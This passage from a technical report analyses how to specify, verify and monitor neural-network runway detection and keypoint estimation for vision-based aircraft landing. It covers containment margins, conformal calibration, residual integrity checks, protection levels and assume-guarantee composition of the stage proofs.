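If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, its IoU with the true box is (1 − s)/(1 + s), so a shift of one third gives an IoU of 0.5. Seen from the centreline, the box is as wide as the near edge of the runway, so for a 45 m wide runway this shift is 15 m at any range. A system that steered by the centre of the box would need an IoU of at least 0.915 to keep a purely sideways shift within 2 m.

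Most designs use the box only for cropping, where a shift is harmless as long as the runway stays inside the crop. For this use, the problem with IoU is that it can give similar scores to a box that cuts off part of the runway and one that contains all of it. The box with every edge 5 pixels too far in scores 0.865 and cuts off all four corners of the runway, while the box with every edge 5 pixels too far out scores 0.874 and cuts off none.

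A margin around the box can make up for this. Suppose the software extends the box on each side by a fraction m of its own width and height. If the IoU is at least t, the predicted box must cover at least a fraction t of the true width, because the shared area cannot otherwise be large enough. A side can then fall short by at most 1 − t of the true width, while the predicted box is at least t of the true width. The extended box therefore contains the whole runway whenever

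m ≥ (1 − t) / t, or equivalently t ≥ 1 / (1 + m)

Daedalean's system tripled the box, which corresponds to m = 1, so an IoU of 0.5 is exactly enough to guarantee containment. In the worst case, the detector finds only the left half of the runway, and the tripled box just reaches the right edge. Ferreira and colleagues crop with a margin of 0.2 times the box size because their tracker's box may miss some of the corners. If that margin applies to each side, guaranteeing containment requires an IoU of at least 0.83. A proof at t = 0.5 would therefore guarantee containment in Daedalean's system but not in Ferreira and colleagues' system.

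### Specifying containment directly

Computing the margin from IoU discards information, because the verifier has already bounded each edge. If every edge is within 5 pixels, the guaranteed IoU is 0.865, which gives a margin of 16%, but a margin of 4% (5 pixels on a box 125 pixels wide) is enough.

Let the true box have left, right, upper and lower edges L, R, U and D, and let l, r, u and d be the predicted ones, with rows counted downwards. Write w = r − l and h = d − u for the predicted width and height. The crop contains the runway with at least c pixels to spare on every side if

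l − m w ≤ L − c

r + m w ≥ R + c

u − m h ≤ U − c

d + m h ≥ D + c

The allowance c is there because a corner at the edge of the crop has no grass visible beyond it, which probably makes it harder to locate. All four conditions are linear in the network's outputs, so an ordinary verifier can check them without a separate step for IoU.

With m = 0.2 and c = 10 on the illustrative runway, no IoU threshold separates acceptable boxes from unacceptable ones. A box with every edge 12 pixels too far in is acceptable and has an IoU of 0.69. A box whose only error is a left edge 27 pixels too far in fails, even though its IoU is higher, at 0.80.

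A specification that only requires the box to contain the runway would accept a box around the entire image, so it also needs a cap on size, w ≤ W_max and h ≤ H_max. The keypoint tolerance can be used to set this cap. In a crop like Daedalean's, which is three times as wide as the box and 128 pixels across, rounding can shift the near and far corners relative to each other by up to 3w/128 camera pixels. The 2 m lateral tolerance allows a shift of 4.5 pixels, so w can be at most 192 pixels. This leaves no margin for the network's own errors, so a practical cap would be tighter. A minimum IoU of 0.5 would let the box grow to 270 pixels, twice the true width.

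Intersection over the true area, I/A, often written IoA, also expresses containment. It equals 1 exactly when the box contains the whole runway. A threshold below 1 is of little use because cutting a single row off the bottom of the illustrative box removes both near corners but still leaves an IoA of 0.993.

### Margins calibrated on data

The runway study that most closely matches these requirements is statistical. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) call a detection robust if its IoU is at least t and its IoA is 1. The IoA condition keeps all the corners inside the box, and the IoU condition stops the box from growing too large.

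They chose the margins by conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors on labelled data to set the size of a safety margin. The procedure needs n calibration images that played no part in training. On each image, it records how many pixels each side of the predicted box falls short of the true side, with a negative number if the box extends beyond it. To have all four sides right with probability 1 − α, each side gets a quarter of the permitted failures (a Bonferroni correction). The margin for a side is then the k-th smallest of its n recorded shortfalls, where

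k = ⌈(1 − α/4)(n + 1)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 399 images and α = 0.3, k is 370. A new image whose shortfall is equally likely to take any place in the ranking has at most a 7.5% chance of exceeding the 370th. Over four sides, the chance of any failure is at most 30%.

The method needs an error measure that never gets worse as the box expands. IoA meets this requirement, but IoU falls again once the box grows past the runway, so the guarantee covers only containment. Zouzou and colleagues checked the IoU condition afterwards.

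They fine-tuned small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, from a widely used family of fast detectors, on LARD. They then tested fixed pixel margins and margins proportional to the box, all with α = 0.3. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of objects found). Conformal mAP counts a detection as correct only if it also contains the whole runway.

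| Detector and margin | Runways fully contained | mAP, before and after | Conformal mAP, before and after | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 96.9, 92.7 | 0.8, 56.9 | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 96.9, 96.2 | 0.8, 55.8 | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 98.1, 95.1 | 1.3, 55.8 | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 98.1, 96.7 | 1.3, 52.7 | 9.9 pixels |

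Without added margins, two detectors that scored nearly perfectly on the usual measure almost never enclosed the whole runway. A detector trained to match the true box will put each side slightly inside about as often as slightly outside, so all four sides are outside on only about one image in 16.

Conformal mAP also understates how good the improved detectors are. When a detector outputs one box per image, a box that fails lowers both precision and recall, so the score is roughly the square of the share of boxes that pass. A share of 77.1% gives about 59%, close to the 56.9 in the table.

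All four versions contained more than the target 70% of runways. Zouzou and colleagues attribute the surplus to the Bonferroni correction, which allows for the case where the four sides never fail on the same image. A single score would avoid the correction. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) match predicted boxes to true ones by the smallest margin that, added to every side, would cover the true box. Calibrating that margin requires only one ranking. But every side then gets the same margin, although in the runway study the left side needed 10 to 18 pixels on average and the top only 3 to 8.

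A box that could lose a corner of the runway on up to 30% of images would be useless for landing. α can be smaller, but k must not exceed n, so n must be at least 4/α − 1. A failure rate of 1% needs at least 399 calibration images, and a rate of one in 100,000 needs at least 399,999. The margins would also grow, because they would have to cover the worst errors in the calibration set.

### An average over images, not a worst case

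Unlike a proof about one image, the conformal guarantee gives a probability averaged over the draw of both the calibration images and the new image, as Andéol and colleagues explain. It does not hold for each image separately, and no method can make it do so without further assumptions. If half the images are taken close to the runway and the detector's boxes contain the runway in 99% of those, they could contain it in only 55% of the distant images and still average 77%. Calibrating separately for each range of distances would reveal this difference but require more data.

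The guarantee also requires the new images to resemble the calibration images, so margins calibrated in clear weather come with no guarantee in haze. Successive frames of one approach tend to fail together because they show the same runway and sky. A 1% failure rate per image could therefore mean that one approach in a hundred has no usable crop at any point.

The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. For each calibration image, a verifier can bound the largest shortfall of each side over all small changes to that image. If the calibration uses these bounds instead of the measured shortfalls, then for at least 1 − α of new images on average, the box enlarged by the resulting margins contains the runway under every such change to the image. The verifier runs only before flight, so its speed matters little. Zouzou and colleagues mention a faster, related method that uses networks with a built-in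 limit on how quickly their outputs can change.

### Whether the detector reports the runway at all

Every property so far assumes that the network outputs a box. Detectors in actual use can miss a runway or choose a wrong candidate, but the network that Cohen and colleagues verified cannot, because it always outputs exactly one box, as four coordinates with no confidence score.

The minimal requirement is that at least one candidate keeps a score above the threshold τ:

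max over j of s_j(x) ≥ τ for every x in X,

where s_j is the score of candidate j. The yearly verification contest includes a problem of this type. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the network is a cut-down version of the YOLOv2 detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels. It divides the image into 13 × 13 cells and outputs five boxes for each, 845 in all. The property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object with a high enough score after any small change to the image. A counterexample has to suppress every such box at once.

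Requiring one particular candidate to stay above the threshold is stricter and easier to check. *ROSAR* (2024), which covers object detection in sonar images, uses a property of this form and also requires the predicted class to stay the same. It states that verifying detectors of realistic size is infeasible in most cases, but verifiers can now bound the worst-case IoU of YOLOv3 variants when the image contains a single object.

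Neither version of the property is enough for landing, because a high score does not show that the box is in the right place. Daedalean's detector tracked a river with two bridges, and a requirement on scores alone would have accepted that. The score and the containment conditions have to hold for the same candidate, and it has to be the one the software passes on. A verifier can establish this by picking a candidate g that meets the containment conditions on every image in the set, and then proving

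s_g(x) ≥ τ and s_g(x) > s_i(x) for every x in X

for every candidate i that might fail them. The comparison can leave out candidates that also contain the runway, which allows harmless swaps. Most of the 845 candidates lie far from the runway and should have scores so low that crude bounds rule them out.

Andéol and colleagues instead set the threshold τ statistically, calibrating it so that, on average, the share of images with fewer remaining boxes than true objects stays below a chosen level. They then calibrate the margins. The failure rate permitted at this step includes the failures already allowed for the threshold, because no margin can recover a runway that the detector has dropped. When calibrating τ, they count boxes without checking their positions, so an image with one runway passes if one box remains, even if that box surrounds a bridge.

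### Duplicate boxes and complete detectors

Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. NMS is hard to verify because a tiny change in score can change which of two overlapping boxes it keeps.

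A landing system that uses only the highest-scoring box can leave NMS out of the proof, because NMS never deletes that box. NMS matters when later software chooses among several runways. The boxes of two crossing runways can overlap heavily, and NMS may then delete the correct one as a duplicate of the other. Parallel runways carry less risk. From the illustrative position, their boxes do not overlap if the thresholds are aligned and the centrelines are more than about 113 m apart. Some newer detectors avoid the issue. Ultralytics' YOLO26, for example, can run without NMS.

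For systems that keep NMS, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, verify the detector and NMS together against the disappearance of an object. They first estimate the range of each network output under a given distribution of image changes. They then prove that NMS keeps the object for all outputs within those ranges, and refine the result step by step. Because the ranges are estimated, the guarantee is probabilistic, and an image change that is rare under the chosen distribution could still make the runway disappear. This may be acceptable for sensor noise, but it gives no protection against an attacker who searches for such a change.

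### Choosing the correct runway

A detector can pass all these tests and still draw an accurate box around the wrong runway. Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with at least two runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. When they labelled LARD 2.0, they counted a visible runway as a target if the aircraft was inside that runway's approach cone, which extends 3 degrees to either side of the centreline and from 280 m to 6,000 m before the threshold. An "extended" category covers aircraft slightly outside these limits.

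More than one runway can satisfy this rule. At 6,000 m, 3 degrees is 314 m to either side. If two parallel runways are 210 m apart, an aircraft lined up with one is also inside the other's cone until it is about 4,000 m from the threshold. Up to that point both labels are correct, so the labels don't train a detector to favor the runway the aircraft is cleared to land on.

Detectors also don't reliably limit their detections to runways inside the cone. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the cone, and it still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the extended category. This generalisation is sensible for a general benchmark, and their extended mAP does not penalise it, because the metric counts whichever of these extra runways gives the detector its best score. A high extended mAP is therefore no evidence that a detector picks the right runway.

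Choosing among the candidates requires information from outside the image. The simplest rule uses the aircraft's approximate position and heading to predict where the assigned runway should appear, then takes the nearest candidate. With the illustrative camera, two runways 210 m apart are 105 pixels apart at a range of 6,000 m, so the prediction must be accurate to within about 52 pixels, or one degree of heading. At 1,000 m, the heading error can be up to 6 degrees. The specification can then require the chosen candidate to be correct for every image in the set and every position and heading error within stated limits.

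If the approximate position comes from satellite navigation, the camera is no longer an independent check on it. A spoofed position more than 105 m to the side would make the software select the neighbouring runway, and the camera would confirm the false position. Identifying the runway by its order in the image, such as "the left one of two", avoids this dependence but works only when the detector has found both runways, and in Daedalean's failed approaches the parallel runway came into view first.

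## Stating tolerances as probabilities and checking them in flight

Even with the right runway in the crop, no corner network will meet a 2-pixel tolerance on every image an aircraft records in service. A verifier can cover all brightness changes up to a limit because that set is easy to define, but nobody can define the set of all future approaches, which would surely include images where the network misses any useful tolerance. For ordinary variation in scenery, light and sensor noise, a specification therefore has to limit how often large errors occur.

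A worst-case bound remains the right choice for deliberate or persistent errors, which do not behave like random draws.

### What a probability has to state

A probabilistic tolerance could read

P(|e_cross| > 5 m) ≤ 10⁻⁵

A tolerance stated as a probability has no definite meaning until the specification defines which images the probability covers. An average failure rate over all approaches can hide a much higher rate in haze, just as the average for box margins can hide failures at long range.

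The specification must also define whether the probability is per frame or per approach. Suppose one frame in 100,000 fails, and each approach lasts one minute at six frames per second. If the failures are independent, about one approach in 280 contains a failure. If they cluster, as few as one approach in 100,000 contains a failure, but every frame of that approach fails.

Finally, the claim needs a confidence level. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 100,000 fails, developers would need about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. They therefore usually fit an error model, most often a normal distribution, to a much smaller sample and use it to calculate the rate of rare failures. The result depends on the model being accurate for errors larger than almost any in the sample.

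### From corner uncertainty to pose uncertainty

Some networks output a standard deviation for each corner coordinate as well as the coordinate itself. Collect the variances, and any correlations between the errors, in a covariance matrix Σ_y. Since a small corner error δy changes the pose by M δy, the pose error has covariance M Σ_y Mᵀ. If PnP weights the corners by the inverse of Σ_y, this simplifies to

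Σ_q = (Jᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ J)⁻¹

where J again contains the derivatives of the projected corners with respect to the pose.

For the illustrative runway, if the errors in all coordinates are independent with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the pose has standard deviations of 0.8 m laterally, 1.0 m in height and 10 m along the track. About 70% of the lateral variance comes from uncertainty in roll. If another instrument supplies the exact attitude, the lateral standard deviation falls to 0.23 m.

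Independence between corner errors is a strong assumption. Valentin and colleagues (2024) had seen corner errors in real sensor data that were sometimes correlated, so they simulated errors with a correlation of 0.7 between corners. Estimators that ignored the correlation reported uncertainties that were too small, because an error shared by all corners does not average out. With the attitude supplied, the 0.7 correlation raises the lateral standard deviation on the illustrative runway from 0.23 m to 0.35 m.

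They also passed the pose covariances from one real approach to a Kalman filter, using frames at least a second apart because by then the correlation between successive errors had fallen below a third of its maximum. Filtering halved the uncertainty. The stated uncertainty stayed realistic for each position component separately, but not for the three together. The joint uncertainty matters for vertical guidance because e_glide combines height error with distance error, so its variance depends on how the two vary together.

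### Whether the stated uncertainty is right

Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they match the actual errors. For example, calibrated 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Valentin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the four runway corners on LARD images, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. The networks' mean errors were 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, as reported earlier. They checked calibration on the network with the 0.80-pixel mean error, whose typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel. Its intervals were close to calibrated but slightly too narrow, and enlarging every standard deviation by about 20% would correct this on the validation images.

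That correction comes from the same 1,261 images that revealed the need for it. The split between training and validation images was random, so many validation images probably show runways the network had already seen. The results also leave out detector failures, because software drew random crops until one contained the whole runway.

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* uses much more data, an Airbus collection of over a million real images recorded from about 6 km out to touchdown, by day and night. The method adds uncertainty outputs to a trained YOLO-Pose model, a YOLO detector that also predicts keypoints, without changing its predictions. For each corner, the added layers predict a 2 × 2 covariance matrix, so the uncertainty can be larger in one direction than another. The method then uses a separate set of images to determine one scaling factor per corner. Training gives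 extra weight to runways that appear small in the image, because the large ones seen close up would otherwise dominate.

The usual training loss for these models makes occasional large errors more likely. The correction it applies to a keypoint is proportional to r·exp(−r²/2c²), where r is the error and c is a tolerance that grows with the size of the object. When the error is three times c, the exponential factor is about 1%, so training barely corrects large errors. On photographs of people, a normal distribution fitted the resulting errors poorly. For the larger of two networks, the stated and actual coverage differed by 6 percentage points on average. A Student-t distribution, which allows more large errors, reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

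On the landing images, the normal distribution fitted well. The paper attributes this to the simpler geometry of runways and to corners being hidden less often. The position uncertainty calculated from the corners was less accurate than the corner uncertainty because the linear map is inaccurate at long range and the calculation treats the camera's calibration as exact. In fog at Charlotte, which differed from the training data, the network failed in several frames, and the predicted uncertainty did not consistently indicate these failures.

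The published coverage curves run from 1% to 99%. An integrity claim may need 99.9995% coverage, and good calibration at 99% is only weak evidence of good calibration at that level.

### The residual check

Four corners provide more coordinates than the pose requires, and a runtime check can use this redundancy. Satellite receivers do the same in receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which tests whether the signals from different satellites are consistent with one position. *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (Joerger, Chan and Pervan, 2014) derives the two main versions step by step, and the landing papers adapt the residual-based one.

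The software first computes the pose, giving less weight to uncertain corners. It projects the known runway corners back into the image from that pose and subtracts the network's predictions. Each difference is a residual. Dividing the residuals by their predicted standard deviations, squaring them and adding them up gives a statistic s. If the corner errors are normal with the stated uncertainties, s follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, for which

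P(s > q) = exp(−q/2)

To raise a false alarm in a fraction α of good frames, the software should reject a frame when s > −2 ln α. For α = 1%, the threshold is 9.2, which at six frames per second gives a false alarm about every 17 seconds if frames are independent. For α = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is 23, and false alarms come about every four and a half hours.

The algorithm printed by Valentin and colleagues instead computes the chi-squared density at s, here ½ exp(−s/2), and rejects the frame if the density is above a threshold. The density is highest at s = 0, where the corners fit perfectly. With a threshold of 0.005, this rule would reject every frame with s below 9.2 and accept every frame above it, the reverse of what it should do. Their text describes the correct comparison of s with a threshold, and they evaluated the method using s itself, so the error does not affect their results.

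Reversing the inequality would fix the rule for four corners but not for more keypoints. With 16 keypoints there are 26 degrees of freedom, and the density is highest at s = 24 and very low near zero, so a rule that rejects low densities would also reject unusually good fits. Comparing s itself with a threshold works for any number of keypoints.

The printed algorithm also removes the part of the residuals that a pose change could explain, and then divides by the standard deviations. This order is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* divides first, which is correct in general.

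### What two degrees of freedom can detect

PnP absorbs six of the eight dimensions of corner error into the pose. On the illustrative runway, one of the remaining two measures whether the near and far edges tilt consistently, and the other measures whether their widths are consistent. The table gives the linear map's predictions for some errors, assuming a standard deviation of 1 pixel per coordinate. The residual is √s, calculated without noise, and the check raises an alarm at 3.0 for α = 1% or 4.8 for α = 10⁻⁵.

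| Corner error | Resulting pose error | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Near corners 6 pixels right, far corners 1.5 pixels right | 2 m left | 0 |
| All corners 5.2 pixels right | 0.1° in heading | 0 |
| Far corners 3 pixels too low | 1.3 m too low, 0.08° in pitch | 0 |
| Near right corner 10 pixels too far right | About 70 m too close, 2.2 m left | 0.4 |
| Far edge 3 pixels too wide | 1.4 m too close | 2.1 |

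The check is most sensitive to errors that hardly affect the pose, such as a wrong width at the far edge. A near corner that is 10 pixels off causes a large pose error but leaves almost no residual, because PnP relies mainly on the near edge to estimate distance.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check on a mistake their network had made, placing the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They simulated this error on all validation images, and the residuals were clearly separated from the normal ones. The same mistake would be hard to detect on the illustrative runway, where it would move the far edge down by 2.5 rows and widen it by 1.6 pixels. Adjusting the estimated height and pitch accounts for the downward shift, and the widening leaves a residual of only about 1.1. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the check would detect the mistake in about 5% of frames. The mistake is more visible on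 a shorter runway or from closer in, so the check's power needs to be calculated for each geometry.

### Protection levels

A frame that passes the check can still contain an undetected fault. The protection level is a bound that allows for this, and *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* derives one for each component of the pose. It treats ordinary corner errors as normal noise with the predicted standard deviations. A fault is any larger departure, such as a corner placed on the wrong marking. For component j, the protection level is

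PL_j = g_j λ + k σ_j

The term k σ_j covers noise, where σ_j is the standard deviation of the pose component and k depends on the permitted risk. The term g_j λ covers faults. Here g_j is the pose error per unit of residual for the most harmful undetected fault in any one corner, and λ is the residual at which the check would still miss that fault with the permitted probability.

The paper's baseline permits a total risk of 10⁻⁵, split equally between noise and faults. For noise, this makes k about 4.57. For faults, the baseline assumes that each corner fails independently with probability 10⁻⁴, so about 4 frames in 10,000 contain a faulty corner. The check is then allowed to miss (5 × 10⁻⁶) / (4 × 10⁻⁴) = 1.25% of the faults. With a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, λ is about 7.

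For the illustrative runway, take the 5 m that the earlier perception contract allowed at this distance as the lateral alert limit. With a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the formula gives these lateral values:

| | Full pose from four corners | Exact attitude supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Noise term, k σ | 3.7 m | 1.0 m |
| g | 5.7 m | 0.42 m |
| λ | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Protection level | 44 m | 4.2 m |
| Alert limit | 5 m | 5 m |
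| Decision | Unavailable | Available |

When the system estimates the full pose, the noise alone would fit within the alert limit, but the possibility of one undetected bad corner adds 40 m and makes the system unavailable. Supplying the attitude leaves five degrees of freedom for the check instead of two, which makes a bad corner much easier to detect. However, an error in the supplied heading also shifts the position, and the remaining 0.8 m margin allows a heading error of only about 0.04 degrees.

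The 44 m figure also applies the linear map far outside its valid range. It comes from the worst undetected fault, which moves a near corner sideways by about 140 pixels, more than the width of the near edge. If the corner moved outwards by that much, the residual would be little more than half the linear prediction, so even larger faults could go undetected. Computing a bound for certification would require solving the full PnP problem for faults of this size.

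In the paper's simulation of a 3-degree approach, the along-track protection level at 2 km exceeds 700 m for a full pose estimate. Supplying the attitude reduces it to below 140 m, with sideways and vertical levels of about 2.5 m and 6 m. All the levels are proportional to the corner noise.

These are calculated bounds. The paper does not count how often actual pose errors stayed within them, in simulation or on real images, and it leaves tests on LARD to future work. It also does not measure the fault probability of 10⁻⁴. Satellite navigation has years of monitoring records for estimating such a figure, but no comparable record exists for runway corners.

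The bounds are also sensitive to errors in the stated uncertainty. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than the network predicts, as in the LARD calibration, noise exceeds the k σ term about 28 times as often as intended. Heavy tails can increase the rate even more. Valentin and colleagues (2024) simulated errors, a quarter of which came from a distribution three times as wide as that of the rest. A single coordinate with such errors exceeds 4.57 of its own standard deviations about 400 times as often as one with normally distributed errors.

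### Errors that match another pose

The main objection to residual checks is that incorrect corners can still be perfectly consistent with each other. If the near corners move 15 pixels to the right and the far corners move 3.75, they form exactly the image of a runway seen from 5 m further left. The residual is then zero, so no threshold would detect the error. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as corner errors become more correlated and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

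The protection level does not cover this case either, because it assumes that at most one corner is faulty. With four corners and an unknown attitude, the method cannot handle two faults, since the two remaining corners do not determine the pose. If corners fail independently, two or more fail together in about 6 frames in 100 million, but glare or a snow-covered threshold could displace both near corners at once. If that happened in one frame in 100,000 and caused an error beyond the protection level, it would use up the risk budget.

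Satellite navigation has the same weakness. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability* states that no conventional RAIM method can reliably detect dangerous errors caused by simultaneous satellite faults. The problem is probably worse for a camera, because all the corner estimates depend on the same lens and network.

Some coordinated errors occur without an attacker. If the detector detects a parallel runway of the same size instead of the intended one, the corners fit that runway perfectly, and the position is wrong by the distance between the two centrelines. The predicted standard deviations may still be small because the corners are sharp and easy to locate.

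An attacker can look for such errors. Because the network also predicts its own uncertainty, the same image change could shift the predicted corners while keeping the predicted standard deviations small. Calibration describes average behaviour on images like those in the calibration set, and an image built to cause an error is not typical of that set. Conformal prediction has the same limitation.

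### More landmarks

Each extra keypoint adds two degrees of freedom to the check. In the simulation reported in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, the along-track protection level at 1 km fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20. As the number of keypoints n grows, the fault term shrinks roughly as n^(−3/4) and the noise term as n^(−1/2). With five or more keypoints, the method can also allow for two faults at once.

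The extra points must be visible when they are needed. In the Airbus images used in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, an average of 3.4 of the 4 runway corners were visible, compared with 4.7 of the 5 runway lines. Lines could therefore keep a check working after the near corners leave the image. However, the paper measures only how accurately the network finds the lines, not whether they improve the pose.

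More landmarks make a partial fault easier to detect, because the displaced points must be consistent with all the others to go unnoticed. But checking landmarks against each other cannot detect an error that moves them all as a change in any of the six pose parameters would. A camera that has shifted in its mount, an offset in the runway database or the choice of a parallel runway causes this kind of error, and checking 30 landmarks detects it no better than checking four.

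### Independent sensors

A separate attitude source reveals corner shifts that look like a rotation. Detecting shifts that look like a change of position, including the 5 m sideways shift, requires another source of position.

In an invented example, satellite navigation has a lateral standard deviation of 1.5 m and the camera 0.8 m, with independent errors. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 1.7 m. A false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ requires an alarm threshold of 7.5 m, and the camera must be about 11.5 m off before the comparison detects the error 99% of the time. This would catch the choice of a parallel runway but miss the 5 m shift. A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, which matters if the camera is meant to detect satellite spoofing.

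Inertial sensors can reveal a jump in the estimated position, because the aircraft cannot move 5 m sideways between two frames. They are much less useful for detecting an error that is present from the first frame or grows slowly.

Detecting fog and other unfamiliar conditions requires a monitor that examines the image instead of the fit. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses vision-based landing as its application. An image monitor can only flag images that look unusual, and a clear view of the wrong runway may look normal.

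### Worst-case proofs before flight

A proof made before flight can limit coordinated errors directly. To keep the lateral error within 2 m, the joint keypoint tolerance requires the sideways shifts of the near and far corners to differ by at most 4.5 pixels. The residual check cannot detect this difference, but it does detect the two combinations of tilt and width that the joint tolerance does not limit. A designer who has both methods can therefore use the check for inconsistent errors and the verifier for consistent ones.

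The proof should also cover the predicted standard deviations, since the check and the protection level both depend on them. This adds little difficulty in the LARD networks, which compute the standard deviations by exponentiating the output of a single linear layer. The exponential increases with its input, so bounds on the linear layer's output give exact bounds on the standard deviations.

Such a proof holds even if an attacker alters the image, as long as the altered image belongs to the input set. These sets are still very small, as in the white-noise proofs on Boeing's landing network. A patch of paint beside the runway threshold changes the image much more than such noise does, so those proofs do not cover it.

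## Joining the stage specifications into one claim

A proof about the detector and a proof about the keypoint network do not add up to a proof about the landing system. Each holds only under its own assumptions, so every stage has to deliver what the next stage's proof assumed. Let Aᵢ be the set of inputs that the proof for stage i covers, and let Gᵢ be a set that contains all of that stage's outputs for those inputs. The proofs join if

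Gᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁ for every stage i except the last.

Any image in A₁ then leads to a final output in the last stage's guaranteed set. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

A chain usually accepts fewer inputs than its stages do separately. In an example from *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), each stage accepts a number between 0 and 100 and passes it on with a drift of up to 0.5. A chain of eight such stages accepts only numbers between 3.5 and 96.5, because drift could carry any other number out of range by the time it reaches the last stage. Designers of a landing system therefore have to work backwards from what the autopilot needs.

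Both sets must also use the same units and axes, a condition that *ECM Contracts* (2026) imposes on robot software modules. If the keypoint network reports positions within the crop and PnP takes camera pixels, the interface must include the crop's offset and scale.

Sometimes no stage guarantees what the next one assumes. Daedalean's geometry network assumed that its crop showed a runway. A separate component was meant to reject other crops, but Balduzzi and colleagues disabled it for the test flights because it was unfinished. The onboard computer could also run the detector at most once every 1.4 seconds, or about once in eight frames. In between, software estimated the runway's position from the rotation of the image, so a proof about the detector would have covered only about one crop in eight.

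Assumptions about images can also be hard to write down. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied assume-guarantee reasoning to an Audi network that outputs a car's next waypoint. They had no formula for the images they wanted to cover, so they trained an addition to the network to recognise them. The guarantee may not hold for images that this addition misclassifies.

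### Taking the smaller of two noise levels

Cohen and colleagues combined their detector results with the keypoint results of Kouvaros and colleagues by taking the smaller perturbation in each row. They call this combination naive and offer it as a first idea.

| Change | Share proved | Detector | Keypoint network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
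| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The rule would be right if both networks took the same fixed image as input, since noise below the smaller bound is below both. But the detector was given colour images of approaches to Reykjavík, and the keypoint network was given greyscale images of a different size from Boeing's data, so no image has both proofs. Even on shared images, the two networks together could have a lower pass rate than either alone. If each passes on 90% of the images, both may pass on as few as 80%.

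The crop is the more serious problem. Kouvaros and colleagues changed only pixel values, with no detector in front of their network. In a two-stage system, noise also moves the box, which shifts and rescales what the second network sees. For the illustrative runway and a crop like Daedalean's, moving the box sideways by one camera pixel shifts the contents of the crop by about a third of a crop pixel. Where a white line of brightness 0.8 meets grass of brightness 0.3, this changes a pixel by about 0.16, which is 16 million times the proved noise bound.

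Fainter noise moves the box less, but the movement is probably still too large for the argument to hold. An IoU of 0.5 allows each edge of the illustrative box to move about 21 pixels. If noise of 0.0002 caused that movement, and the movement shrank in proportion to the noise, noise of 10⁻⁸ would move the edges by a thousandth of a pixel. Pixels along the white line would still change by 17,000 times the bound.

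Proving the keypoint property for every crop that the detector's guarantee allows would join the two stages' guarantees. If each box edge stays within 5 pixels of its true position and software rounds it to a whole pixel, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible crops. Luo and Liu needed an average of 11.8 seconds per image in their easiest occlusion test. At that rate, checking every crop of one camera image would take two days. Rounding the edges to multiples of 16 pixels leaves at most two positions per edge, which reduces the total to at most 16 crops and the time to about three minutes. Alternatively, a verifier could treat the crop's shift and scale as variables, as Batten and colleagues did for whole images.

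### A complete specification for the illustrative runway

This invented specification covers lateral guidance between 1,000 m and 560 m before the threshold, close to where Daedalean's operating range ended. The pixel figures apply at 1,000 m and would have to be recalculated for any other distance.

| Stage | Assumes | Guarantees | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | A recorded image, or the same image with its brightness changed by up to 0.004 | The top-scoring box has every edge within 5 camera pixels of the truth | Proof for each image |
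| Crop | That box, with edges rounded to multiples of 16 pixels and each side tripled | All four corners are at least 96 camera pixels inside the crop | Proof by arithmetic |
| Keypoint network | Any of the 16 possible crops of any image in the set | Every corner coordinate is within 2 camera pixels of the truth, and the joint limit below holds | Proof for each image |
| PnP | Those corners and the correct runway dimensions | Lateral error of at most 1.7 m at the moment of exposure | Proof, once the remainder of the linear map is bounded |
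| Timing | An image at most 0.3 s old and a sideways speed of at most 1 m/s | Lateral error of at most 2 m when the autopilot uses the estimate | Arithmetic, with the delay measured in tests |
| Autopilot | That error, a start within 3 m of the centreline, and no wind | The aircraft stays within 3 m of the centreline | Proof for a simple model |

For the joint limit, let a and b be the average rightward errors of the near and far corners in camera pixels. Let t_near be half the amount by which the near right corner's downward error exceeds the near left corner's, and define t_far in the same way. The linear map then gives the lateral error in metres, and the limit is

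|0.44 (a − b) + 0.95 t_near + 0.24 t_far| ≤ 1.4

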